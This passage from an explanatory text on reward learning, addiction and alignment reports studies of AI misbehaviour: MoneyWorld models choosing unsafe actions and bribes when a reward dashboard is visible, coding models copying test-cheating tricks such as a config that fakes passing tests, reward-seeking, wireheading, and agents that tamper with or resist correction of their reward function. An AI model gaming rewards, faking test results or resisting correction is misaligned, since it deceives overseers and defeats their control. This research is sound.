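$$\frac{A}{1 + d}.$$

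A cigarette is worth 5 when smoked, and resisting it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. Ten days beforehand, the cigarette is worth 5/11 = 0.45 and the benefit 10/14 = 0.71, so the smoker intends to resist. At the moment of choice, the cigarette is worth 5 and the benefit only 10/4 = 2.5, so she smokes. Her preference reverses two days before the cigarette is available. With the constant discount factor $\gamma$ used earlier, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, so her preference would not reverse.

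Precommitment means acting before the reversal to make the tempting choice impossible or expensive. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested this with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered them a savings account into which they could deposit their own money for six months. If a urine test then showed no nicotine, they got the money back. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. Even so, the whole group offered the account, including those who declined, was about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test six months later.

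In contingency management, patients regularly provide urine samples and receive a voucher or a chance at a prize for each one that is free of the drug. Because the reward arrives within minutes, it loses little of its value to delay discounting and can compete with the drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling and randomly assigned half of them to receive vouchers too. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The longest period of continuous abstinence averaged about 12 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the other group.

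Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) ran a larger trial with 415 stimulant users at community clinics. About 19% of those who could win prizes stayed abstinent for the full 12 weeks, compared with 5% of those who received usual care. The gain is substantial, but most people in the prize group still did not stay abstinent throughout.

Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared rewards with precommitment among 2,538 people who wanted to stop smoking. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with another $650 if they quit and lose if they didn't. Nine in ten people accepted the reward when offered it, but only 14% accepted the deposit. After six months, about 16% of those offered the reward had quit, compared with 10% of those offered the deposit and 6% of those given ordinary help. The deposit worked better among people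 who would have accepted either scheme, but the reward led to more quitting overall because far more people were willing to accept it.

These trials also count against the simple form of Redish's model of addiction, in which a drug's value grows without limit. If that were true, a voucher worth a few dollars could not compete with the drug. But many addicted people do respond to modest, prompt rewards, just as most of Lenoir's rats chose saccharin over cocaine. Others do not respond, which fits the finding that only some mice kept pressing when it hurt.

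The benefit can outlast the payments, although it shrinks. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials of contingency management for illicit drug use. In urine tests taken up to a year after the rewards stopped, the odds of abstinence were about 22% higher for people who had received rewards than for people who had received other treatments. Caitlin Notley and colleagues (2019) pooled 33 smoking trials with over 21,000 participants. People offered incentives were about 1.5 times as likely to have quit at the longest follow-up, at least six months after the start, and the advantage persisted in trials where payments had ended before then.

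## Money and other means that become ends

Many people with cocaine dependence stayed in treatment for vouchers, which are useless until exchanged, because they had learned what the vouchers would get them. Any agent that learns from delayed reward has to value some things as means to a reward, because most useful steps bring no reward of their own. This becomes a problem when the agent, or whoever sets its reward, values such a means for its own sake.

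### How a means acquires value

Suppose the cleaning robot earns ten points for cleaning the hall, which it can reach only after a stop at its charger. The first success raises its forecast for the hall. On later trips the charger leads to a place with a good forecast, so the robot's forecast for the charger rises too. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it settles at 9, although charging itself earns no points. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a chess player who cares about protecting the queen only as far as this helps to win.

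Value learned this way can change with experience. If the owner locks the hall for good and the robot corrects half of each error, the charger's value falls from 9 to 4.5, then to 2.25, and soon to almost nothing. But suppose the designer notices that robots that charge more also clean more, and turns this correct forecast into a reward by giving the robot five points for every minute on the charger. The robot gets these points whether the hall is open or locked, so experience will never teach it that they are a mistake.

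Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, used the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where a subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve. This can happen inside an agent that started with the right goal, or before the agent has learned anything, when the designer installs a means as the goal. In the second case, the agent does exactly what its reward favours.

### Three states and a small mistake

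How large must the mistake be to do serious harm? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a very small world in which almost any mistake is large enough. It has three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and otherwise remains there.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on and be certain of reaching the terminal goal.
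- The *terminal goal* has a large reward $M$. After one step there, the agent returns to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward per step. Take $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always tries to move spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, so it earns

$$\frac{100 \times 0 - 1 + 100}{102} \approx 0.97$$

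per step. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 per step, and no policy can do worse.

Now suppose the proxy reward matches the true one except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20$, or 5. Staying there yields a proxy reward of 5 per step, while moving on yields (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step for ever. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the proxy gives $x$ at the instrumental goal, staying is better whenever $x$ exceeds $(x + 100)/102$, which is true for any $x$ above about 0.99. This threshold is less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal.

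This error is easy to make with the instrumental goal because its value is so high. When an agent aims to maximize average reward, a state's value is the total amount by which future rewards from that state exceed or fall short of the long-run average. The table gives each value relative to that of the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy: 97% reward, 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
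| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental and terminal goals differ by 101 in reward but by only about 2 in value, so an observer who judged states by how promising they look would hardly distinguish them.

Marklund and colleagues call a mixture like the one in the last column conflation. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if

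$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$, and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect its ranking of policies, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. In the table $\beta$ is 0.03. The proxy looks almost perfect, but staying at the instrumental goal now earns 1.9 per step and moving on earns about 1. For these values of $M$ and $\epsilon$, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ passes roughly 0.02.

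The first theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta$ above zero, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The proof in the paper's extended version shows that $M > 9/\beta^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta/3$ are sufficient. These conditions are stricter than necessary. With $M = 100$, they cover only conflation above 0.3, about fifteen times the degree that is enough to cause the failure.

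Two features of the world make it this fragile. The state with the high reward is hard to revisit, so its 100 points, spread over a cycle of 102 steps, come to less than one per step. The agent can also occupy a state with high value and poor reward as often as it likes, so a small reward there adds up quickly. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in many larger environments with both features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to later work. They also doubt that real learned rewards will fit their exact definition of conflation.

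### How human choices teach the mistake

A careful designer can avoid rewarding means. This is harder when a program learns the reward from people's choices, because people often choose things as a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case she would be grateful for a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that thinks she likes vegetables will cook more of them.

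The usual method of learning from comparisons, which also trained the robot with the gripper, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Van Roy describes two short clips of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. Neither clip shows the robot reaching the treasure, so on that assumption a viewer should have no preference between them. But a real viewer will favour the clip in which the robot heads for the treasure, and the learning program can fit that preference only by assigning reward to the squares near the treasure.

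Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that a person scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T),$$

and chooses the higher-scoring clip more often, the more so the larger the difference. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward of the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the steps lead to. The program, looking for rewards that account for these choices, reproduces the differences in value exactly. This is their second theorem: with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

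The third theorem puts this learned reward into the three-state world. The agent then earns −1 for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the failure occurs for any $M$ above about 1.01, so it no longer needs a huge prize. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value from them. This reduces the error, though a slight mixture was enough to cause the failure.

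Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) had found similar behavior in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Their agent, trained on a reward learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped at him and missed. To Marklund and colleagues, the missed jumps suggest that the agent also received reward for nearly catching him, which would be a separate error.

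Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment often practice resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward learned from transcripts of good therapists would probably score each short success highly. A cured patient leaves and produces no more successes, so the highest-scoring therapist might keep patients resisting for a minute at a time and never move them on to longer periods.

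One possible remedy, proposed by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024, is to fit the choices with both a reward function and a value function. The program can then attribute a viewer's preference for a promising position to what the position could lead to. It has to separate reward from value very accurately, since even a 2% error is too much in the three-state world.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

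Designers rewarded programs for means to a goal long before they began learning rewards from people. When the main reward came only at the end of a long task, they added smaller ones for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer and at first did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it nearer. A football-playing program rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark reported a racing boat that kept circling through the same few targets and never finished a lap.

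Rewards for exploring can have the same effect. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post, compares a program that walks to a goal, where the episode ends, with one that wanders forever through a large world, collecting a bonus for each new place. If both collect the same bonus $b$ per step until one reaches the goal, wandering is better whenever the goal's reward is less than $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With a bonus of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold is 99, whether the goal is ten steps away or a thousand. The post partly blames the goal's distance, but distance matters only if the route to the goal offers fewer new places than wandering does. The simplest remedy it proposes is a bonus that shrinks with every visit, so that it eventually runs out in a limited world.

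In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a promising state and a penalty for leaving it. Suppose the charger has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Driving onto the charger gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Driving off at the next step gives −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. If the agent stays on the charger instead, each step gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and over an endless stay these penalties add up to −9 after discounting, which also cancels the initial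 9.

The same thing happens on any path. Added up with discounting, the extra rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the later potentials cancel, as the drives did in Metoyer's sum, and the leftover term at the far end shrinks to nothing. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so their order stays the same. The designer can even choose foolish potentials, which slow learning down but leave the best policy alone. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping reward not of this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

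The formula explains a contrast that Marklund and colleagues report. Rewarding an agent with the value of each state traps it, but W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) pointed out that rewarding it with the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much worse that action is than the best one, preserves the best policy. An advantage is the reward plus the change in value, less a baseline, so it amounts to shaping with value as the potential. In the three-state world, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.97 at every step and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. However, Knox and colleagues' agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

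A guarantee about the best policy also doesn't ensure that a program will learn it. Metoyer's reward for relieving needs followed the same formula without discounting, with $-D$ as the potential. His agents discounted later rewards and their episodes ended, so the guarantee held only approximately, but most of the agents with the button failed because they never learned the best policy.

### Raccoons that would not let go

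Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements, using methods they had learned from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961), they described a raccoon that was supposed to drop coins into a metal box in return for food. It picked up a single coin easily but had some trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before releasing it. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box, sometimes for minutes. The habit grew worse with practice, even though it delayed the food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

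Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" did so briskly at first. Over the following weeks, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day.

The Brelands attributed the raccoon's behaviour to what they called instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and dip their food and pigs root for theirs, and after enough pairings with food, the coins began to attract the same behaviour. The coin stopped working as a means because the raccoon was treating it as something to eat. If the raccoon had merely overestimated what a coin would buy, it should have put the coin in the box sooner. Such a forecasting error also doesn't explain why the delay grew, since the raccoon got no reward while it was rubbing the coins.

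Animals can also treat a token as a means rather than an end. In experiments that John Wolfe published in 1936, chimpanzees worked for tokens they could exchange for grapes, and they learned to prefer these tokens to brass ones that bought nothing.

### Money as tool and as drug

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and that its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. Mill needed to explain this because he held that people ultimately desire only happiness. He argued that, through long association, a means to happiness can become part of a person's happiness.

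Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, asked what biological basis the desire for money could have. Most strong human motives, such as hunger and sexual desire, clearly help people survive or reproduce and have counterparts in other animals. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it, and people from cultures without money soon learn to want it when they move somewhere that uses it.

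In what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, money is an incentive only because, and only as far as, people can exchange it for other things. If so, money needs no special psychology, just as screwdrivers need none. Drug Theory adds that money also acts like a drug, imitating a natural incentive without providing its benefit. Lea and Webley's idea of a drug covers much more than chemicals that act on the brain. They call saccharin a "perceptual drug" because it tastes of sugar but does not nourish, and they put the painted sticks and giant eggs of Tinbergen's experiments in the same class. They think the instincts that money exploits include those for trading and for playing with objects. They conclude that Tool Theory leaves some facts about money unexplained and that a complete account needs both theories.

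Some evidence suggests that people respond to money itself, apart from what it buys. In Roper and Vecera's experiments, Monopoly money captured participants' attention even though they knew it was worthless. In 1997 Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky described two people with identical jobs. One gets a 2% rise when prices are steady, and the other gets a 5% rise when prices go up by 4%. Most people who were asked which of the two was doing better economically correctly chose the first. In another group, most people who were asked which was happier chose the second. They may have understood inflation perfectly well and still expected the larger percentage rise to make someone happier.

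Both findings can be explained without treating money as a drug. Adults have used banknotes in thousands of purchases, so ordinary learning would give the look of a banknote a value that takes time to fade. Drug Theory compares money to saccharin, but saccharin acts on the receptors that respond to sugar, and nobody has identified a signal that money imitates. The theory's terms "trading" and "play" also cover so much behaviour that almost any use of money could count as one or the other. Wolfe's chimpanzees learned to work for tokens too, which makes money seem less exceptional.

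Tool Theory has the opposite weakness, in that it can explain nearly everything. Lea and Webley count display and protection among the uses of money as a tool. A rich old man who keeps saving may be insuring himself against illness, impressing his neighbours or holding power over his heirs, so a large unspent fortune doesn't show that he wants money for itself. A better test is how people treat money when it loses its buying power. During hyperinflation they rush to spend their wages before prices rise again, and turn to foreign currency or barter. Any attachment they have to the notes is usually too weak to stop them, which suggests that most people, most of the time, value money more as a tool than as a drug.

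### When it does no harm

In the three-state world, an agent whose proxy gives a reward of 0.9 at the instrumental goal behaves perfectly. It collects the reward and moves on because staying would earn less than completing the full cycle. Liking a means is harmless if the liking is too weak to compete with the end, if the means cannot be repeated, or if more of it soon stops being attractive. A cook who enjoys chopping onions still serves dinner because the recipe calls for a limited number of onions.

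Treating a means as an end can also help an agent. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied how evolution might select reward functions and found that the successful ones often reward the means to an end, because this speeds up learning. Biologists explain the pleasures of eating and play in much the same way. Because eating is pleasant, an animal can feed itself without first working out how each meal will affect its number of descendants.

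Mill thought that some means ought to become ends. People may begin by being honest because it is useful to them, and later care about honesty itself. He considered this desirable because a person attached to virtue benefits others, whereas love of money or power often makes people harmful to those around them. Caring about honesty itself also has a practical advantage, because someone who is honest only when it is useful has to calculate each time, will sometimes calculate wrongly, and is hard to trust. Honesty seldom keeps anyone from the goals it serves, so this case lacks the features that made the three-state world fragile.

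### MoneyWorld

AI agents increasingly work where they can see a running total, such as a balance, a sales figure or a customer rating. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) tested how seeing such a total during training affects a language model. They built MoneyWorld, a set of invented workplace decisions, and report that a model can become "addicted" to the displayed payoff, pursuing it instead of the real task, even in kinds of work it never trained on. The numbers for these experiments are second-hand, taken from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper.

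For each decision, the model gets a role, a task, a situation and a list of actions in plain English. Every action has two hidden scores, one for the money it earns and one for its true quality, and the action that earns the most money is a poor one. Training rewards only the money, and the researchers use the quality score to see how much quality the model has given up.

In one version of MoneyWorld, the wording of the menu reveals which action earns money. Che and Wu trained three copies of a model there, one that saw the dashboard, one that did not, and one that saw random figures. All three learned to pursue money, and true quality fell from about 8.5 to 3. The dashboard made no difference. Changing the displayed balance did not change the choices of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A model that can already tell which action earns money gains nothing extra by reading the display,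 so training does not reinforce reading it.

Che and Wu then designed decisions that each secretly reward one style of action, such as speed or appeasing the user, and only the dashboard reveals which. An action in the rewarded style earns about 14, while an honest action that solves the problem earns about 4. Guessing the style earns less than 3 on average. With five equally likely styles, for example, a guess would earn an average of 14/5 = 2.8. A model therefore does best by obeying the dashboard if it can see it, and by being honest otherwise.

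| Model and test, with the display necessary | What the model chose |
|---|---|
| Trained with the dashboard, dashboard shown | The displayed target in 97–100% of new cases |
| The same model, target rewritten | The new target |
| The same model, dashboard hidden | A money-chasing action in about 10% of cases |
| Trained with a hidden or random dashboard | The honest action throughout |

When the researchers varied how much the display revealed, the habit strengthened gradually, from almost never following it to always doing so.

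The most worrying test concerned safety. The training decisions came from areas such as tutoring, sales and customer support, and none involved safety. The test decisions came from other areas, including legal intake, hiring and healthcare triage, and each offered a safe action and several unsafe shortcuts. Before training, the model always chose the safe action. Afterwards, it chose an unsafe one whenever the dashboard showed that doing so would be rewarded, and the safe one whenever it could not see the dashboard. In a healthcare case, the original model sent a patient's file for review, but the trained model marked it low priority to clear the queue. In another case, the trained model changed a customer's account without waiting for the missing authorisation. Models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families showed the same reversal.

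In a further test, the safe action kept its usual reward, and the dashboard showed a bribe of about three times that reward for one unsafe action. The money-trained model took the bribe in all three runs. When the bribe existed but the dashboard did not show it, the model never took it. A model without the money training took the visible bribe in one run, and in two runs of a longer test. Three runs are very few, and in each one the model either tried the unsafe action and settled on it completely or never found it.

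These results are neat largely because of the training method. In the cleanest experiments, the model learned from the score of every available action, including those it had not chosen. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the chosen action. With that method, the habit carried over to new non-safety tasks in about 77–83% of cases, though the safety reversal was still complete. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random during training. All the decisions were single multiple-choice questions, whereas working agents take many steps and can write free-form responses.

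"Addiction" is too strong a word here, as it was for the euphoric images, because training never rewarded the model for the true quality it sacrificed. There is also a simpler explanation. A panel that names the rewarded style resembles an instruction, so the model may have learned to do whatever the panel names, regardless of the reward. Researchers could test this with a panel that names one style as the most heavily penalised. A model that follows instructions might still choose that style, while one that seeks reward would avoid it.

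OpenAI has described a similar case in a model at a late stage of training. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. OpenAI measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Because a model may distrust statements in the prompt, OpenAI creates those beliefs by training the model further on invented articles and textbooks in which the claim about the grader is true. This also removes the claim from the prompt, so a model that still changes its answers cannot simply be obeying text there.

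A company with a dashboard would take the same precaution under either reading. Hiding the display during risky decisions eliminated the unsafe choices in MoneyWorld, but they returned in full when the display was restored. Training the model where it can tell which actions are rewarded without a display would keep it from depending on one, although the models trained that way in MoneyWorld still pursued money.

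## Whether a captured agent's goals change

In MoneyWorld, the model stopped making unsafe choices when the dashboard disappeared and resumed when it came back. Training had changed the model's policy, but it may not have changed its goals. A model with a new goal should look for another way to reach it if the usual way is blocked, and may resist attempts to restore the old one. A model with only a new habit does nothing unusual until the cue reappears. Similarly, a compulsive gambler may have come to want something new, or may be pursuing an old goal badly.

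### How capture spreads through the cycle

Each step of a decision uses the output of the step before it, so a fault in one step tends to affect the others. Slot machines show how this can happen.

A woman bets a dollar across twenty lines of a slot machine. Its colours and sounds have accompanied past wins, so they catch her attention, as formerly rewarded colours did in the visual search experiments. One spin returns 40 cents. She has lost 60 cents, but the machine plays its winning tune. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that novice players sweated about as much after such a disguised loss as after a real win. If the machine pays more than the stake on 10 spins in 100 and part of the stake on another 18, it plays the tune 28 times. A player who counts each tune as a win will believe she wins nearly three times as often as she does.

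Her reasoning starts from that count. When two symbols match and the third stops just off the line, a win seems close, even though each spin is independent of the last. Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) found that people enjoyed near misses less than complete misses. But when people had picked the winning symbol themselves, near misses made them more eager to keep playing.

At home she says that she broke even. Psychiatrists count lying about how much one gambles as a sign of gambling disorder. Because of the lie, her husband sees no reason to add up the bank statements. The next day she bets again to recover the loss, using money he would have protected if he had known. Each round reinforces the pattern. The machine's sounds become more attractive, she remembers more celebrations than wins, and her larger debt gives her a stronger motive to believe a win is coming and to hide the last loss.

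Any step that still works can interrupt the sequence. A display of her total losses would correct her count, and a husband who opened the statements could limit her spending. Neither would help much if she no longer cared about winning. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed machine gamblers in Las Vegas, and some told her that they played to keep playing. Money mattered to them mainly because it bought more time at the machine. Telling such a player the correct odds would not stop her, because she isn't mistaken about them. But some gamblers ask casinos to ban them, so an older goal can survive alongside the new one.

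Capture can also pass from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models until they cheated on tests, then gave code from these models as reference examples to models without this training. One cheat was a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. After seeing ten examples from a model that mainly used this cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%.

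The copying models had no further training, so their goals were presumably the same as before. They treated the code as evidence of how to do the job. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued down a chain of models after the model that started it had left. In chains of Gemini models that copied a different cheat, a command that ended the test early, justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive as it was passed on. Code review reduced the cheating, though separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

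### Does a learner come to want reward?

A model that can work out what its grader likes will score well on almost any task, so some researchers expect long training to produce agents that pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a reward-seeker. A terminal reward-seeker treats reward or approval as an end. An instrumental one pleases its grader to serve another goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Both behave well in front of a competent grader, but an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to continue once graders lose their power over it.

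Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that this misreads what reward does. In the simplest version of the training methods he had in mind, the program updates its policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, $\alpha$ is a step size and $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward sets the size and direction of the change. It need not be among the inputs from which the policy chooses its next action.

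When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has just been processing images of rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the routines that find and carry rubbish. The robot can learn these routines without representing reward or wanting it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things. A robot that cared about rubbish and understood its reward button might avoid the button, because it could predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning.

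The argument doesn't cover every learner. Aslanides's maze agent compared plans by the reward they would bring, so reward was its target by construction. Language models are also a difficult case, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating machines before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "what will the grader check?" can occur early in training, and reward can strengthen it like any other thought. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both.

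Whether an agent's goals change also depends on whether it is still learning. *Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs Success Metrics* points out that people learn and act at the same time, while a model whose training has ended only acts. Accidentally pressing a reward button could start to change a person or a continual learner, but it would not change the trained model's policy.

### Why people avoid heroin

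In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses the example of addictive drugs to distinguish reward from how people judge plans. He observes that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but people judge a plan in advance by their learned value function, which scores it as bad. Some people also change the reward to match that judgement. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

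Byrnes asks the reader to consider why this could trouble a programmer, even though it seems reassuring about wireheading. The person taking naltrexone has edited their own reward function to suit their present values. A program could do the same with values its designer never intended. Reward normally corrects a mistaken value function after the agent has acted, but the correction comes too late if the act was to edit the reward function or to copy the program beyond the designer's reach.

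The comparison also gives only limited assurance that an agent would be protected. Most people know about heroin from the experience of others, but an agent that encountered the first drug of its kind would have no such warning. A forecast made before the first dose can change after it. A sound judgement also may not last until the moment of choice, as with the smoker whose preference reversed two days before the cigarette.

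Tomasik (2014) attributes the difference to whether an agent judges an action by the utility function it has now or the one it will have afterwards. If it uses the later function, its best action is to rewrite that function to report the highest possible number. The same rewrite is disastrous by its present function, because the agent would stop improving the things it now cares about.

Tomasik applies this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, in a version that would make a woman believe that she, her family and the world were perfectly happy. The machine would satisfy her goals for her own happiness, but her children would lose their mother and her work would stop. By her present goals she should therefore refuse, even though she would have no complaint once inside. Tomasik is unsure of the general conclusion. He says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves,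 and he expects an agent could do so by accident, for example through a mistaken change to its beliefs.

### One choice, scored twice

A mining robot earns one point for each diamond it delivers, and a register in its memory holds the total. It is considering whether to mine 10 diamonds or to write 1,000 into the register and mine nothing.

| Plan | Score by the future register | Score by the present reward function |
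|---|---|---|
| Mine 10 diamonds | 10 | 10 |
| Set the register to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues express the difference by writing $R(S_t; \Theta)$ for the reward that a reward function $\Theta$ assigns to the state of the world at time $t$. The function in force may itself change, so $\Theta_t$ is the one in force at time $t$. An ordinary reinforcement learner deciding at time $k$ maximises

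$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

which scores each future state by whatever function is in force by then. If the robot can replace the function with one that always returns 1,000, it gains by doing so. The alternative is to maximise

$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

where the function in force now scores every future state. The only change is in the subscript. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), who met the problem while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code.

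The second formula chooses mining because the present function counts diamonds. A robot that already wanted a large number in its register would score the second plan at 1,000 by its present goal too, so it would overwrite the register. Tomasik's point about timing therefore needs the addition that judging by present goals protects whatever goals the agent already has, including bad ones. Judging this way gives a person who cares about her family a reason to avoid heroin, but it can also give someone who now cares only about heroin a reason to avoid treatment.

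### Rocks and diamonds

An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function may still have a reason to interfere with the function it will have later. Everitt and colleagues identify such reasons with causal influence diagrams, which contain a point for each decision, each reward and each relevant feature of the world. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

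In a causal diagram, an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every chain from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

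For the ordinary learner, one chain runs

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2,$$

from an action through the state of the world to the reward. This is the route the designer wants. Another runs

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2,$$

from the action through the reward function, and it allows tampering to pay.

The paper's main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The implemented reward is

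$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal}),$$

where each setting is either +1 or −1. At the start the settings are wrong and reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them, so that diamonds count +1 and rocks −1. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular square.

Unlike other designs, an ordinary learner switches both settings to +1 and collects everything. It then earns 2 points for one diamond and one rock in the goal, although the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

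| How the agent plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
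| Uses the function the user would have given it under a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

The second agent has no interest in inflating its score. But it foresees that after a correction its later self would push diamonds and remove the rocks, which is bad by its present function. In the diagram, the troublesome chain now runs through its own later action:

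$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would preserve their goals for this reason. The third agent lacks this incentive because it plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions, so it doesn't count a correction as a loss when it plans.

### What judging by present goals leaves open

The agent that avoids the user never wireheads, but it still resists correction. Its present function is wrong, and because it judges by that function, it preserves the mistake. The same principle gave the right answer in the mining example because the function there was right.

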